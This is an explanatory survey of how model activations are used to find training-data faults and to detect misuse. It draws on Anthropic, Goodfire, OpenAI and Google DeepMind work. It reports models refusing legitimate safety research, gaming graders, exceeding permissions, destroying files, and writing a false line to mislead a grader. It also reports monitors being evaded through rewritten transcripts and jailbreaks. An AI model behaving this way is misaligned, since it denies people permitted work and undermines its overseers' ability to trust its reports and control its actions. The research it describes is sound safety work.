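Somebody who writes in English normally wants an answer in English, whatever their first language. Detecting traces of another language in an English prompt would be useful to a model only if its training had taught it to reply in that language. The researchers suspected, and later found, fine-tuning examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. These examples could have taught the model to reply in Russian, because a translated prompt would keep some signs of the original, such as odd phrasing, and the model would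 learn that these signs predict a Russian answer.

The researchers don't report that anybody removed the faulty pairs. They also don't describe training a model without the pairs to see whether the switching stopped, which would directly test whether the pairs caused it. The system card doesn't mention the pairs.

Anthropic says that "earlier versions" of Opus 4.6 switched languages, so it may have fixed the fault before release, but faults can also become rarer without a fix. Anthropic describes another early version that sometimes recounted instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in one of Anthropic's published experiments. An older model, Claude Opus 4, had done the same, and Anthropic believes the cause was training on transcripts released with that experiment. The behaviour was much rarer in the final Opus 4.6, although nobody had applied a remedy. The verbalizer's output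 still mentioned Jones Foods when the model's reply didn't, so the association had remained in the activations.

It is also unclear how much the NLA was needed, since a language detector might have found the same pairs. But the detector would also have flagged legitimate examples, such as translation requests, and an engineer would have had to notice that some of the prompts were themselves translations, which the NLA suggested directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the NLA's advantage was that nobody had to ask it a question, since it is hard to think of one that would have led to the same observation.

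This case is a demonstration, though on a commercial model rather than a laboratory one, because no public source reports a change to the model. The activations led researchers to look for bad training data, and they found some. If Anthropic removed the faulty pairs, the case would be contributory, because the odd replies started the investigation and researchers used the activations to narrow it down.

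### Knowing the answer and writing another

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a second case in which NLAs helped them trace strange behaviour to training data. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out the right answer to a problem but kept writing a wrong one, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one example, the area of a triangle came to 24 cm², but the model repeatedly wrote 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and after many corrections gave 48 as its final answer.

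The answer key incorrectly gave 48, and reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for that answer. The model had apparently memorised it as a result, while its calculation kept producing 24. According to Anthropic, answer thrashing often occurred on problems with incorrect keys. An attribution graph traced the "48" to a feature that promotes writing 48, which was already active while the model read the problem. The verbalizer's output for a token in the problem statement included "the standard answer is 48". Both results suggest that the 48 came from memory rather than a calculation error.

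Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write, however, that they already suspected the model had memorised wrong answers when they used NLAs to investigate. Comparing the model's working with the answer key would reveal the same conflict without using activations. The internal evidence therefore at most corroborated their suspicion.

Again, Anthropic's account doesn't mention a repair. *Answer Thrashing*, a web summary of the system card for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the rate of answer thrashing was about 70% lower than in Opus 4.6. Corrected answer keys might explain the drop, but so might a different set of problems.

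### Monitoring a training run

In both of these cases, people noticed odd behaviour and then looked inside the model. Anthropic has also tried starting from activations to find training problems that nobody has noticed yet. NLAs are too slow for this, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and even one transcript becomes impractical to process beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. SAE features take much less compute.

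For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tracked features related to evaluation awareness during reinforcement learning. One group of these features was active for a genuine reason in about 1 in 1,000 transcripts. These transcripts revealed several kinds of training environment (a task together with its files, tools and grader) that made the model suspect it was being tested. One was meant to teach the model not to be drawn into increasingly emotional conversations. It began with many turns that someone else had written in the model's name, and the model wondered whether the whole exchange was a test. Other environments were broken. In one, the model had to use an empty database, and in another it had to prove a theorem it had found to be false.

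An empty database and a false theorem are faults in the training data, so the features had led to something worth fixing. But the model's suspicion usually appeared in the text of the transcripts, so a search for phrases such as "this is a test" might have found many of the same ones. Anthropic doesn't report repairing these environments, so this case demonstrates the method but doesn't show that it changed training.

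Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview, a model it finished in early 2026, on a larger scale. It gave the model only to selected partners, largely because of the model's skill at hacking. According to the system card, the monitoring procedure starts with a list of worrying concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading). For each concept, software builds pairs of texts that differ in whether the concept is present. A feature that is active on one side of the pairs and inactive on the other becomes a detector for that concept. Researchers also added features they had found while investigating individual transcripts.

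At intervals during training, the software sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest value in each one. It flagged a transcript if this value was higher than in about 99% of a reference set. Because this threshold is relative, it produces flags even when nothing is wrong. If the new transcripts resemble the reference set, a sample of 100,000 will yield about 1,000 flags for every feature.

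Most flags therefore need to be discarded. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the team discarded those in which the feature was active for an innocuous reason. A deception feature, for example, may activate when the model reads an article about fraud or writes a dishonest character in a story. After another filter for worrying behaviour, people read the worst clusters.

Anthropic published three examples of what they found:

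- The model searched the computer's files for anything related to how its work would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active during the search.
- In a task that it was supposed to do in a web browser, the model decided that its tools weren't good enough. It opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands directly. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active.
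- The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool for deleting. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered this.

The third example best shows why a company might want such a detector. Emptying the files was a valid solution to the task, so a grader that looked only at the result would have rewarded it. Anthropic is concerned that this reward might also teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as morally binding, and that the model could then do the same in other tasks. The cause was an ordinary software bug, which is easy to fix once it is known.

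All three transcripts show in plain text what the model did. Anthropic also has a model read the transcripts to monitor training, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a test of a key part of that system. It caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to rate them as severe. It was unreliable when the model did only the part of a task that would be graded, or gave a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. The testers also had Mythos Preview use up to ten rounds of feedback to rewrite transcripts that the monitor had caught, and about 40% of the hacks then fell below the threshold for severe.

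Features might help most with hacks like these, where the text looks innocent. In describing the feature monitoring, Anthropic doesn't report how many problems the features caught that the text monitor missed, so it is hard to know how much the features added.

One transcript from the Mythos Preview audit comes close to being such a case. The model was told not to use macros, a kind of shorthand in code, but it used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA explanations described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, an idea that appeared nowhere in the model's written output. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* calls it "a deliberate attempt to deceive", which is a strong reading given that the tool is known to invent details. Anyone who read the program could see the false line, and only the motive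 came from the activations.

Anthropic's only evidence that the monitoring changed anything is a remark in the system card that "we sometimes mitigated training issues surfaced by this feature monitoring pipeline". Anthropic also says it never used the features directly as a training signal. This was a precaution, because if training penalised the model whenever a deception feature was active, the model might learn to deceive without activating that feature, and the detector would stop working. Repairing a broken environment doesn't carry the same risk, because the features play no part in the reward.

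This is the only case so far in which Anthropic says both that it found a training problem by looking inside a model and that it acted on it. Contributory is the safer grade, because Anthropic doesn't name any issue it fixed, and the text monitor may have flagged the same ones. If "surfaced" is meant literally, the features revealed the problems, and at least some of the fixes would count as decisive. Anthropic used the same kind of monitoring again for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, so it evidently thought the method worth keeping.

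### Two repairs that began with behaviour

The most detailed account of a data repair starts with a fault that people noticed in the models' behavior. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused some of its requests for help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem with a set of reasonable research requests. The Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% of them, and Opus 4.6 refused 14%.

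Anthropic found that small changes of wording often avoided the refusals. The model seemed to react to a style of writing common among people trying to misuse it, such as explaining at length why a request is legitimate. The team then examined the activations of Opus 4.6 as it refused to help build a tool for making safety tests more realistic. Features for harmful and deceptive requests became active as the model read the part of the request saying that the tested model shouldn't be able to tell it was being tested. This was consistent with the team's existing explanation.

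The model had said that the tool would undermine safety tests, which made little sense because the tool was meant to improve them. The researchers also used the features to check whether this claim was a cover story for some other motive. They saw no new features for concealment or false excuses at that point in the reply, and concluded that the model really did represent the request as harmful. This is weaker evidence than an active feature would be, since an SAE can lack a feature for the concept in question, but the replies alone probably could not have settled the matter.

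The *Alignment Risk Update* describes the repair. Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing datasets for teaching safe behaviour in tasks where the model acts on its own. The imbalance made the model refuse prompts written in a certain style. The team could test this by rewording prompts and counting refusals, and it showed that the style was the cause before changing anything. It then corrected the balance without adding any examples of safety research. Anthropic doesn't say whether this correction caused the drop from 60% to 14% or came later.

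Outside testers noticed the fault, and experiments with wording identified the trigger. The model's internal features supported this diagnosis, which would very probably have led to the same repair without them.

Anthropic made a larger change to the training of Mythos Preview, also in response to the model's behaviour. Employees who tried an early version found that it sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task, such as giving itself extra permissions or destroying files in its way. Anthropic then added several training environments that provoke such actions and penalise them. Some begin after the model has apparently already misbehaved, so that it learns to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse.

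Researchers also examined the model's activations during reckless actions. Anthropic reports that features for unsafe or rule-breaking behaviour were often active, so the model had some representation of the problem and went ahead anyway. The team had some success linking the behaviour to training data that had rewarded it, but found it difficult to explain the effects of training through more general internal mechanisms. In explaining the new environments, Anthropic cites what employees saw during the trial and says the main reason was that the training data had not covered situations like these. Here too, the internal evidence corroborated the other evidence. Anthropic adds that mistakes in building the earlier environments may have contributed, and that it is correcting those separately.

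## Predicting what a dataset will teach before training on it

Anthropic's feature monitoring can find faulty data only after a model has begun to learn from it. Finding it before training would be cheaper. Several groups have tried to forecast what a dataset will teach by passing it through a model that has not yet trained on it.

Most of this work uses preference data, in which each example has a prompt and two replies, one a judge chose and one the judge rejected. The forecast lists which of the model's features are usually more active, or less active, when it reads the chosen replies than when it reads the rejected ones. If features for flattery are usually more active on the chosen replies, training will probably make the model more flattering, even if no judge meant to reward flattery.

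### Scoring 260,000 preference pairs

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, calls its version of this idea predictive data debugging. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested it mainly on Dolci, a set of 259,922 preference pairs. The research institute Ai2 built Dolci to train Olmo 3, a language model whose data and training recipes are public. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes chosen replies more likely and rejected replies less likely.

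In theory, ideal preference training changes the model's probabilities like this:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, and π* is the probability after training. The reward r is how strongly the data favour the reply, and β limits how far training moves the model. If β is 1 and two replies start out equally likely, an extra point of reward for one makes it about 2.7 times as likely as the other after training. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of separate amounts for qualities such as accuracy, politeness and flattery. If the extra point came from flattery, subtracting it would leave the two replies equally likely.

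To find out which concepts the data reward, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on example replies. They then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on its activations and grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. For each preference pair, they checked whether each feature was active on more than 1% of the tokens in each reply. A feature scores +1 if only the chosen reply passes this test, −1 if only the rejected reply does, and 0 otherwise. A cluster's score is the average of its features' scores. If a cluster for refusals has ten features, and six score −1 while the other four score 0, the cluster scores −0.6, which means the pair teaches the model to refuse less.

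The researchers also sorted the pairs into 512 topics, without using the judge's choices. They compared each cluster's average score within a topic to its average across all other topics. If the refusal cluster averages −0.5 for crime fiction and −0.1 elsewhere, the difference of −0.4 suggests that the data discourage refusals in crime fiction in particular. Subtracting the outside average corrects for general differences, such as chosen replies being longer. The researchers repeated the comparison on two halves of the data and kept only results that had the same sign in both.

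A companion analysis picks out the pairs whose prompts most strongly activate a given group of features, then looks for differences between their chosen and rejected replies. This can reveal lessons that apply only to certain prompts, such as flattering people who ask about physics.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on Dolci and compared its replies before and after. In the analysis of the whole dataset, a straight-line fit using the predicted changes in the feature clusters accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (an R² of 0.9). The analysis that starts from prompts reached an R² of only 0.58, partly because many of its prompt groups make up about 0.1% of the data.

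The R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test prompts came from Dolci itself, and the researchers measured both the forecast and the outcome with SAE features. If the SAE had no feature for a new behaviour, that behaviour would be missing from both measurements. The result therefore doesn't mean that the method predicted nine out of ten changes in behaviour.

### Four ways to block a lesson

Once engineers know that a dataset teaches something unwanted, they can remove the examples responsible. Bhalla and colleagues call this data filtering and applied it to whole pairs or single tokens. They also tested three methods that keep the data.

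Reward shaping changes how much the model learns from each pair. DPO tracks Δ, the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen reply, minus the same amount for the rejected one. The modified version minimises

L = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s₊ − s₋))

where σ is the logistic function, s₊ and s₋ measure the unwanted concept in the chosen and rejected replies, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has a λ of 0. The pull that a pair exerts on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ + λ(s₊ − s₋)), which is 0.5 at the start of ordinary training, when Δ is 0. Now suppose that λ is 1 and the chosen reply scores 2 points higher for flattery. The pull falls to 0.12, so the model learns about a quarter as much from this pair. If the chosen reply instead scores 2 points lower, the pull rises to 0.88. Reward shaping can therefore teach the opposite of an unwanted lesson,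 whereas filtering can only stop the lesson.

Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, and inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "use emoji liberally". The idea is that if the steering or instruction already produces the behaviour, training doesn't have to change the weights to produce it. Engineers remove the steering or instruction after training.

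The researchers tested all four methods on a fault they had planted. They rewrote about 5% of the fine-tuning replies and 5% of the preference pairs to work goblins into the answers, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half its replies to unrelated test questions. All four methods greatly reduced this. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents the test as proof that the company can find and fix a known bug. The test is better evidence that Goodfire can fix a bug than that it can find one, because the researchers built their goblin direction from separate examples written for that purpose, and a search for the word "goblin" would also have found the planted data.

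### What Dolci taught by accident

Dolci's real faults were a harder test. The forecast was that training on Dolci would weaken the model's refusals of dangerous requests. Many of the pairs responsible presented such a request as fiction. In one, the prompt described a lawless imaginary world and asked for help finding a drug dealer there. The chosen reply complied, and the rejected reply refused.

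Safety tests confirmed the forecast. The researchers then scored every pair along a refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They used the scores either to shape the reward or to remove the 5% of pairs that most strongly favoured compliance over refusal. The largest model in the table, Tulu 3, was trained on a different preference dataset.

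| Model | Harmful replies before DPO | After DPO | After DPO without the worst 5% of pairs | After DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Reward shaping also reduced compliance with harmless requests. Olmo 3 7B complied with 98.0% of them after ordinary DPO but only 80.4% after reward shaping, which is below the 89.6% it started from. Filtering was a better compromise for this model, with 93.2% compliance and slightly higher accuracy on general benchmarks than ordinary DPO. For the two smaller models, these results are the best from several settings, so a new run might do slightly worse.

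An ordinary safety test would have revealed the problem after training, though not which pairs had caused it. Few people would have thought to test for the lessons that depended on the prompt. DPO taught the model to supply many more links, most of them invented, when people asked for resources on sensitive subjects. It also taught the model to praise people who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although its scores on general flattery tests hardly changed. One cluster of pairs involved fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen replies contained the scene in detail, while the rejected ones were polite refusals.

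Finding these lessons turned out to be easier than removing them. Bhalla and colleagues tested each behaviour on 100 prompts, with these results:

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best fix using activations | Text filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 399 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsense physics (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | – |
| Fan-fiction content (1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
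| Naming the benchmark a question describes | 8% | 25% | 23% | – |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it came from a simple text filter that removed every pair with a web address in the chosen reply. Removing the fan-fiction cluster did not help. The researchers later found a much larger cluster of the same stories in the earlier fine-tuning data, so the model had probably learned to write them before it saw any preference pairs.

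The researchers blame their assumption that a reward is a sum of independent parts. Flattery about physics overlaps with politeness and with flattery in general, so it is hard to subtract on its own. Similarly, when they tried to stop the model from overusing bold text, it often used fewer tables and emoji too. SAE features were more precise than most other tools here, but reduced the formatting less.

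In September 2026, three months after the paper, Ai2 described the project as an example of what outsiders can do with fully open training data. Ai2 doesn't seem to have revised Dolci or trained a later Olmo differently because of the project. Ai2 (2026) announced Olmo Hybrid in its March newsletter, too early for that model to benefit. The case is therefore a demonstration, though a realistic one, because a serious developer had used Dolci and the faults were real. Goodfire is building the method into its commercial platform, Silico, so a customer may have changed a dataset because of it without reporting it publicly.

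### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and four co-authors introduced persona vectors in 2025 in work with Anthropic. The method starts from a character trait that the engineer names, rather than from an SAE's features. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can build a persona vector from just a plain-language description of the trait.

Bhalla and colleagues used a larger version of the recipe. For the trait "playful", a language model writes five pairs of instructions, one in each pair telling the model under study to be playful and the other telling it not to be. That model answers 240 questions under each instruction, which gives 2,400 replies. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for playfulness, and the researchers discard replies that don't match their instruction. They then average the activations over the tokens of each remaining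 reply. The persona vector v is the mean of these averages for the playful replies minus the mean for the non-playful replies.

The vector can then score training data. If h₊ and h₋ are the activations for a chosen and a rejected reply, the difference between their projections onto the vector is

d = (h₊ − h₋) · v / ‖v‖

Suppose v, the direction for playfulness, is (0, 3, 4), which has length 5. A chosen reply with activation (1, 2, 3) has a projection of (6 + 12)/5 = 3.6. A rejected reply with activation (2, 1, 1) has a projection of (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4. The difference is 2.2, so the pair favours playfulness. If most pairs in a dataset have positive differences, training on it will probably make the model more playful. Bhalla and colleagues use each reply's highest projection across its tokens, and put the difference into the reward-shaping formula as s₊ − s₋.

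The researchers used this to strengthen traits as well as suppress them. Stronger reward shaping for playfulness across all of Dolci made the model steadily more playful and less capable. Its average accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points at the weakest setting and 10.7 at the strongest, where it could barely solve logic puzzles. A narrower version, which rewarded a poetic style only in the 6,400 or so pairs whose chosen reply was creative writing, worked better. Accuracy stayed within about one point of the ordinary model's, and judges preferred the new model's stories and poems.

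Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning. Suppose a dataset would raise the model's average projection onto a flattery vector from 0 to 3. If engineers add 3 during training, the model has little left to learn about flattery from the data. When the engineers stop adding it, the projection should drop back to about 0. Bhalla and colleagues tried this method in the goblin test, and it worked.

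Steering worked less well for restoring refusals. The researchers first steered the model away from refusing while it trained on some of the chosen replies, hoping it would learn to refuse more strongly to compensate. The share of harmful replies from the 70-billion-parameter model fell only from 19.7% to 17.9%. The refusal direction also had less influence on the models' behaviour afterwards, which suggests that they had learned to bypass the steering. Steering on the rejected replies instead reduced the share to 8.8%, still above the 5.0% that filtering achieved. Steering acts at one layer, and the rest of the network can learn to counteract it. Reward shaping avoids this problem because it changes only the training objective.

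### A toxic persona as an early warning

Some datasets change a model's behavior in ways their contents don't suggest. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model.

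The OpenAI researchers first showed that training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme.

They then compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on a set of test questions and steered the original model with each one. Ten of these features strongly controlled the malicious behaviour. The most powerful, which they named the toxic persona feature, was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. Adding its direction made the original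 GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters during pre-training, and that imitating one is an easy way to produce bad car advice but also leads to other bad behaviour.

The toxic persona feature might also serve as an early warning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures with different proportions of good and bad examples. When 5% of the examples were bad, the feature was already noticeably more active, but the score on the usual 44-question misalignment test was still 0%. That score rose above zero only when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code.

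The researchers measured the feature after fine-tuning, so it serves as a warning rather than a prediction made before training. A company could still use it by training briefly on a new dataset and checking the feature before starting a full run. But it isn't clear how often the warning would be correct. The model trained on 5% bad data may have had a fault too rare to show up in 44 questions, or it may have behaved well.

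A related experiment gives some reason to take the alarm seriously. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks, and the model again scored 0% on the misalignment test while its toxic persona feature became more active. In other tests, the model was more willing to deceive people and remove safety checks. But those were behavioural tests, so a company that had thought to run them would have found the problem without the feature.

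Repairing the model took surprisingly little training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model that had trained on insecure code on secure code instead, and after 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice brought the score down to 0.5%, although that model was still more likely to write insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The repair didn't use the toxic persona feature, so anyone who had noticed the malicious answers could have tried it.

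Later work comes closer to a real forecast. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before anyone has trained a misaligned model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four models with public weights. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

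Wang and colleagues say that developers could build an early-warning system, but they do not describe anyone using one on a product. They also note that their problem was easy because they already knew about the bad behaviour and could produce it at will. Based on the public evidence, both this work and persona vectors are demonstrations, even though the OpenAI team worked on a commercial model.

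### Could a language model just read the data?

One alternative is to give the dataset to a capable language model and ask what training on it would teach. Goodfire argues that a model reading the data has to guess what training will do, while activations allow a direct measurement. This is plausible, but Bhalla and colleagues didn't test it. They report an R² of 0.9 for their own method and no comparable figure for a language model that read the same pairs.

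Having a language model read the whole dataset is practical. To find the creative writing in Dolci, Bhalla and colleagues had a Qwen model classify the chosen reply in all 259,922 pairs. They already relied on GPT-5-mini for part of the interpretation, using it to describe what their feature clusters had in common. A similar model could summarise how the two replies in each pair differ, and software could group and count the summaries. That might well have found the invented links, the physics flattery and the dying fish, which are all obvious to anyone who reads the right examples. In both cases where the researchers tried text filters on Dolci, the filters did at least as well as the fixes based on activations.

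Wang and colleagues compared their feature with a behavioural method, the 44-question test, and the feature reacted to much smaller amounts of bad data. But that test is run on the trained model, not the dataset. Using a language model to check the health advice for errors might have flagged the bad 5% without any training run. Wang and colleagues also say that they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler ways of analysing activations. Orgad and colleagues call this kind of comparison between internal methods grading on a curve.

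Emergent misalignment is also where reading the data seems most likely to fail to predict what a model will learn. A careful reader would notice the security holes and predict that the model would learn to write insecure code. But before Betley and colleagues published their results, few readers would have predicted that it would also start recommending crimes.

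## Misuse and privacy detectors that read a model's activations

However good a model's training data is, some users will ask it for help breaking into computers or making weapons, and others will type in names and addresses that a company has to keep private. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get around the refusal. Companies therefore add detectors that check the traffic while a model is in use.

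The usual detector is a second language model that reads the conversation. This is expensive because the second model has to process all the text again. When Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Haiku to monitor the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running costs rose by about 25%. A probe reads activations that the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no cost.

### From a probe to a safeguard

To build a probe for hacking requests, engineers fit it to the model's activations on examples of such requests and of harmless ones. In use, the probe gives every token a score:

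sₜ = w · hₜ + b

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, w the learned weights and b the constant. The software combines the token scores into a single score S for the whole text, and flags the text if

σ(S) > τ

where σ is the logistic function and τ is a threshold that the engineers choose. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

The obvious way to combine token scores is to average them, and this fails on long texts. Suppose a probe gives 4 to every token of a harmful passage and −2 to every other token. A harmful request of 20 tokens, sent on its own, averages 4, which the logistic function turns into 0.98. If the same request is inside a document of 10,000 tokens, the average is

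(20 × 4 − 9,980 × 2) / 10,000 = −1.99,

which becomes 0.12. A threshold of 0.5 catches the short message and misses the document, even though the probe scored every token correctly.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, met this problem at Anthropic in 2025. They kept the probe's weights but replaced the plain average with a moving average, which favours recent tokens, and took the highest value it reached anywhere in the text:

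mₜ = 0.5 · sₜ + 0.5 · mₜ₋₁

In the example, the moving average is at −2 when the harmful passage begins, and the first four harmful tokens raise it to 1, 2.5, 3.25 and 3.63. One stray token with a score of 4 would raise it only to 1, so a cut-off of 2 would ignore the stray token and catch the passage. (The Anthropic team averaged probabilities rather than raw scores, but the idea is the same.)

Taking the highest value makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, because each extra token gives the moving average another chance to cross the cut-off. Suppose harmless text pushes the average over the cut-off at one token in a million, and these errors are independent. A harmless message of 1,000 tokens then causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, while a million tokens of harmless code causes at least one about 63% of the time.

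A flag doesn't have to mean a refusal. In a two-stage system, the probe checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a costlier classifier, usually a language model, which makes the decision. The average cost per request is

C = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the fraction of requests passed on. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues kept Anthropic's true costs confidential, but for illustration they put a probe at 0.1% of the cost of running the main model and a large separate classifier at 25%. If the probe passes on 5% of requests, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35%, compared with 25% for running the classifier on everything.

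Almost all of that 1.35% comes from running the classifier, so passing on fewer requests would save more than making the probe more efficient. The probe can also be oversensitive, because checking 5% of requests a second time doesn't drive customers away as refusing them would. However, the classifier never checks what the probe lets through, so an attacker may only need to fool the probe.

### Million-token inputs to Gemini

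*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt, which can be about a million tokens long, enough for a large codebase. Hacking requests are hard to detect because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The test data included harmless questions of this sort, such as how a well-known breach happened.

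Training directly on very long inputs worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the saved activations no longer fitted in the memory of Google's chips. The team wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

They first tried designs from earlier research. One was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token instead of treating them all alike. On long inputs it failed in nearly the same way as the plain average, since many small weights on harmless tokens add up. The team's solution was to apply the learned weights only within a window of ten consecutive tokens, slide the window along the text and keep the highest result:

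S = max over t of (aₜ₋₉vₜ₋₉ + … + aₜvₜ) / (aₜ₋₉ + … + aₜ)

Here vₜ is the score of token t and aₜ is its weight. A short harmful passage can now dominate its window however long the full text is, but the nine other tokens in a window can still offset a single odd one.

The table compares this design with older ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to read and classify each input. The rewritten attacks are harmful requests that a language model reworded to hide their purpose.

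| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Short attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 47.6% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 43.4% |
| Sliding window with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 20.7% |

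The moving average caught nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged more than one in eight long harmless inputs and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The sliding window avoided most of these errors.

Kramár and colleagues combined each detector's error rates into a single number, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because real attacks are rare. The sliding-window probe had a combined error of 2.64%, compared with 6.18% for the plain average and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cost more than 10,000 times as much as the probe.

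Combining the probe with Flash brought the error even lower than either detector achieved alone. The team set two thresholds, used the probe's result when its score was very low or very high, and sent everything in between, about 8% of inputs, to Flash. Kramár and colleagues also report that such a pairing can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If every input cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would save less than that, so the inputs passed on may be shorter than average, or the two figures may come from different settings. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

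Google then deployed probes against cyberattacks in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "directly informed" this deployment, and they thank a separate Google team for adding the probes. It is unclear from the statement which design Google installed or what happens to a request that a probe flags. The project began with the need for a safeguard that takes little compute, and tests on activations showed which probes could meet that need. The word "informed" suggests that the findings were one cause among several, so the case is contributory.

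Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses safeguards against misuse of models in use by how much harmful material they cover and how well they resist deliberate attack. The Gemini 2.5 Flash results show why both are needed, since the sliding-window probe did well on ordinary attacks but badly on rewritten ones.

### Anthropic cuts the cost of its classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were language models that checked prompts and replies separately. They were trained on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

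Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then looked for a detector that needed less compute. They trained probes and ordinary classifiers on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The moving-average probe did better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model, but worse than one that used 9%. The plain-average probe did worse than even the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a detector, reusing the computation from all the earlier layers. This detector did about as well as the classifier that used 25%.

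Using either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage of a two-stage system cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. But nobody had tried to break these detectors. The test used attacks made against other systems, and the team warned that probes might hold up worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

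Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They paid people to try to make a series of systems answer eight dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is known as red-teaming. They counted an attack as a serious failure of the system if it produced detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
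|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and replies | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

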